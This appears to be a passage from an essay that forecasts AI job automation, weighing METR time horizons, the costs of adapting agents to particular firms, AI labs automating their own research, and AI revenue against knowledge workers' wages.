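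General ability and adaptation to a particular job could improve at different times. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasts, thinks very long memory could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but he treats the "first day on the job" problem as separate. He thinks solving it would take reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure things one particular agent deals with. Meanwhile, better training methods might produce models that are good at all standard tasks but still worse than people at settling into a specific job. In that case, scores on general tests would be a poor guide to when the insurer can do without its engineers.

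### What time horizons measure

Many forecasts rest on METR's time horizons. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. Even if that trend continues until horizons reach a month of work, the resulting model will not necessarily be an automated employee.

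METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do 8 hours of an established employee's work. The people whose times set the scale averaged about five years of relevant experience but generally had only the instructions given to the AI agents, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score, and agents do worse on such messy tasks. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

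Established employees may be much faster than these newcomers. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, by the blogger tuesdaybornwhale, reports that outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on tasks from METR's own code. The range comes from a single organization, but it changes how we should read the horizons, because a task that takes an outsider 16 hours would take an insider 53 minutes to 3.2 hours.

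The same range could explain why experienced developers slowed down with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour. Many of their tasks took them an hour, which would be 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale, far beyond the model's horizon. METR (2025) suggested a different cause, that automatic scoring makes models look more useful than they are, and both explanations could be true.

How much local knowledge delays automation depends on how an insider's advantage changes with the length of the task. If the advantage is the same factor at every length, the delay is short. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a factor of 5 adds about 9 months and a factor of 18 adds about 17. The advantage could grow with task length, because long projects involve more decisions that depend on history, and the delay would then be longer. It could also shrink, if an outsider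 mainly needs some fixed time to learn the project and then works at an insider's speed.

This table uses invented numbers to show what each possibility would mean. In the middle column, the insider is 5 times as fast on an 8-hour task, and this factor doubles each time the task length quadruples.

| Task an AI completes half the time (outsider's hours) | Insider always 5 times as fast | Insider's advantage grows | Outsider needs 40 hours to learn the project |
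|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours | none |
| 32 | 6.4 hours | 3.2 hours | none |
| 128 | 26 hours | 6.4 hours | 88 hours |
| 512 | 102 hours | 13 hours | 472 hours |

Going from the first row to the last takes two years at the current pace. By then, the model can do more than two weeks of an insider's work if the advantage is constant, but less than two days if it grows. The last column would look strangest from inside a firm, because the agent would seem useless for months and then become able to take on whole projects within a few more.

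Nobody has published the measurements that would show which column is closest. METR lists the difference between low-context and high-context work as a limit of its tests. A useful experiment would time outsiders and insiders on the same tasks, ranging in length from an hour to several weeks. Outsiders would never finish some tasks, because those tasks require information that only an absent colleague has.

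### When setting up an agent pays

Even a capable agent costs something to introduce. Somebody has to connect it to the firm's systems, write down the rules, correct its early work and check that it is safe. Adoption pays when

n × s × y > C

where n is the number of positions that share the setup, s is the yearly saving per position after the agent's running costs, y is the number of years the setup stays useful, and C is its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the setup costs $200,000, each position saves $40,000 a year, and the setup lasts one year. The firm then needs more than five positions. The insurer, with six engineers, would come out $40,000 ahead, while a firm with four would lose $40,000.

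| Case | Setup cost | Years of use | Positions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200,000 | 1 | more than 5 |
| A new model makes the setup obsolete after six months | $200,000 | 0.5 | more than 10 |
| The setup lasts as long as an average worker had in the German study | $200,000 | 9.5 | 1 |
| The agent does most of its own onboarding | $10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The third row helps explain why firms spend so much on training people. Mowshowitz points out that many employees earn their employers nothing for years, and that firms often hire for what they will need in year four. Few firms invest like that in AI, because a better model may soon replace the one they have adapted. If general progress slowed, y would rise and local adaptation would become a better investment, so the slowdown would delay automation less than one might expect.

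The formula assumes that the positions can share one setup. When each position differs in its details, the firm also pays c per position, and the condition becomes n(sy − c) > C. If c is $50,000 and the saving is $40,000 for one year, adoption loses money however many positions the firm automates. Patel's biologist, whose small tasks are specific to her laboratory, is in roughly this situation.

The calculation changes most if an agent does its own onboarding. Suppose it reads the insurer's records, drafts notes, and takes up 100 hours of colleagues' time with questions. At $80 an hour, plus $2,000 for computing, the onboarding costs $10,000. The savings from a single position would cover this in three months.

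The effect on employment would depend on the sizes of firms. Suppose an occupation has 680 jobs, spread over ten firms with 50 each and ninety firms with two each. If adoption costs each firm $200,000, only the large firms adopt, which exposes 500 of the jobs, or 74%. If it costs $10,000, every firm adopts and all 680 jobs are exposed. Local knowledge would protect the jobs in small firms for a while, but they could all become exposed in the same year once the cost fell. A supplier might spread the larger cost over many small firms, but only for the parts of the work those firms share.

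Self-onboarding also has less obvious drawbacks. One early mistake, such as "correcting" the odd rounding, could cost the insurer more than the whole setup. Colleagues who expect the agent to replace them have little reason to answer its questions well.

### AI research inside the laboratories

An AI developer that automates its own research is also the workplace, so it avoids most of the insurer's obstacles. It can train on its staff's sessions without a customer's permission. It can include its own code and past experiments in the training of its next main model, whereas the insurer would have to pay for an adapter and retrain it for each new base model. Its agents can generate enough traffic to run private weights efficiently, and its staff already know how to build training tasks. A developer might hesitate to sell a model that had learned its research secrets, but it could keep a separate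 version for internal use.

The companies' own figures show rapid change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

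All of these figures are self-reported by companies that sell the models, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. The share of code written by models is also a weak measure. Amodei told Patel that a model can write 90% of the lines without doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, which also include testing features and setting up computing clusters. In February he estimated the overall speedup from coding models at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

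The work that AI has not sped up limits the total gain, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish in 74% of the time, or 1.35 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if people had to supervise Claude's work. If Claude did 90% instantly, projects would finish ten times as fast, so automating the last few kinds of work, which need a person's judgment, would add far more speed than automating the first few.

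None of this shows how much Claude benefits from knowing Anthropic in particular, because Anthropic was also releasing better general models while the share rose. A better test would compare the same model at Anthropic and at a software company that had supplied no training data but had equally skilled users and equally large computing budgets. If the model led far more of the work at Anthropic, local training would be a likely reason.

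The laboratories matter for everyone else's timeline because their agents might solve learning on the job. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people, and Kokotajlo thinks faster research could compress 5 to 15 years of remaining work into one to three. Patel finds this very implausible. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he doubts that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that developers would not pay to teach models Excel and PowerPoint if they thought a general learner was close.

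Amodei gave Patel another explanation of that spending. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text did poorly on other kinds, and they began to generalize only when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He says Anthropic builds varied training tasks for the same reason, not to cover every skill. The Abacus.AI experiment, in which a model trained on some projects did better in an unfamiliar one, modestly supports this approach. But navigating code is very different from inventing a new way to learn, and the forecasts diverge most on this point. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo can accept Patel's 2025 account of what AI systems lacked and still expect the problem to be solved by 2030.

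### Revenue against wages

In December 2025, Patel argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do what knowledge workers do. He put those workers' wages at tens of trillions of dollars, about 10,000 times AI developers' revenue, and took the gap as evidence that AI could not yet do their work.

The factor was too large even then. If wages are $20 trillion to $50 trillion, it implies revenue of only $2 billion to $5 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and Amodei put Anthropic's at $9 billion to $10 billion by the end of that year. Their combined revenue was about three orders of magnitude below wages.

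The gap has narrowed since. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Reports put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in mid-August and nearly $70 billion in late September, the latter from Axios, citing unnamed sources. Together the two companies were therefore taking in roughly $105 billion to $135 billion a year, and wages were about 150 to 480 times that. The hundreds of billions that Patel expected by 2030 now look likely to arrive early.

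This growth counts against the idea that AI must learn on the job before it can earn a lot of money. Revenue roughly quadrupled in less than a year, while the memory features in the main products still worked by saving and reloading text. The growth is weaker evidence about automating whole jobs, because Patel had expected high revenue even without that.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. If AI does a task for a tenth of the wage, $120 billion in revenue corresponds to $1.2 trillion of work at human wages. But much of AI revenue comes from people using chatbots for things nobody would have been paid to do.

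Adoption figures show slower change. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings had not risen. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of firms using AI, as measured by a US Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

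### Slow diffusion or missing ability

Patel calls slow diffusion an excuse for what models can't do. He borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled, enterprising immigrants find work in a new economy immediately and expects a truly general AI to do the same. AI should even be easier to hire than a person, because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes, and an employer who has checked one copy knows what the next will be like.

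Amodei replies that diffusion is real and fast, "but not infinitely fast". Startups adopt Claude Code months before large companies do, although it is equally easy to install in both. A large company has to get approval from its lawyers and security staff, persuade managers to spend the money, and plan a rollout to thousands of developers. Amodei limits Anthropic's own spending because he is unsure how long diffusion will take. He thinks the technology might be ready in a year or two, but that trillions in revenue could take another one to five years. A company that bought computing power for the early date would go bankrupt, he argues, if the revenue came at the late one.

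The two men agree that current models lack something. Amodei told Patel that everyone in the room would know if the country of geniuses existed. But "missing ability" covers both general skill and the ability to learn a particular workplace, and several observations could help separate these from slow diffusion:

- **Size of firm.** If approval and paperwork are the obstacle, small firms should adopt first. If the cost of teaching an agent local knowledge is the obstacle, firms with many similar positions should. McKinsey's and the Census Bureau's figures can't settle this, because they come from different questions.
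- **Timing.** Use that rises steadily between model releases points to diffusion. Use that jumps at each release suggests that ability was holding it back.
- **Tenure.** An agent that keeps improving at one firm without a new model or easier work is learning the firm.
- **Who still gets hired.** Where a firm has had the best agents for a year, with no legal or security barriers left, new job advertisements show what the agents can't do.

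The laboratories are the best place to look for the last of these, since they face the fewest barriers to using their own models. Amodei said in February that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, yet they are still employed there. If a newcomer from another company could take over their remaining work within a week, the models probably still lack general judgment. If she needed a year, local knowledge would be the better explanation, even in a company that can train its model on everything it does.
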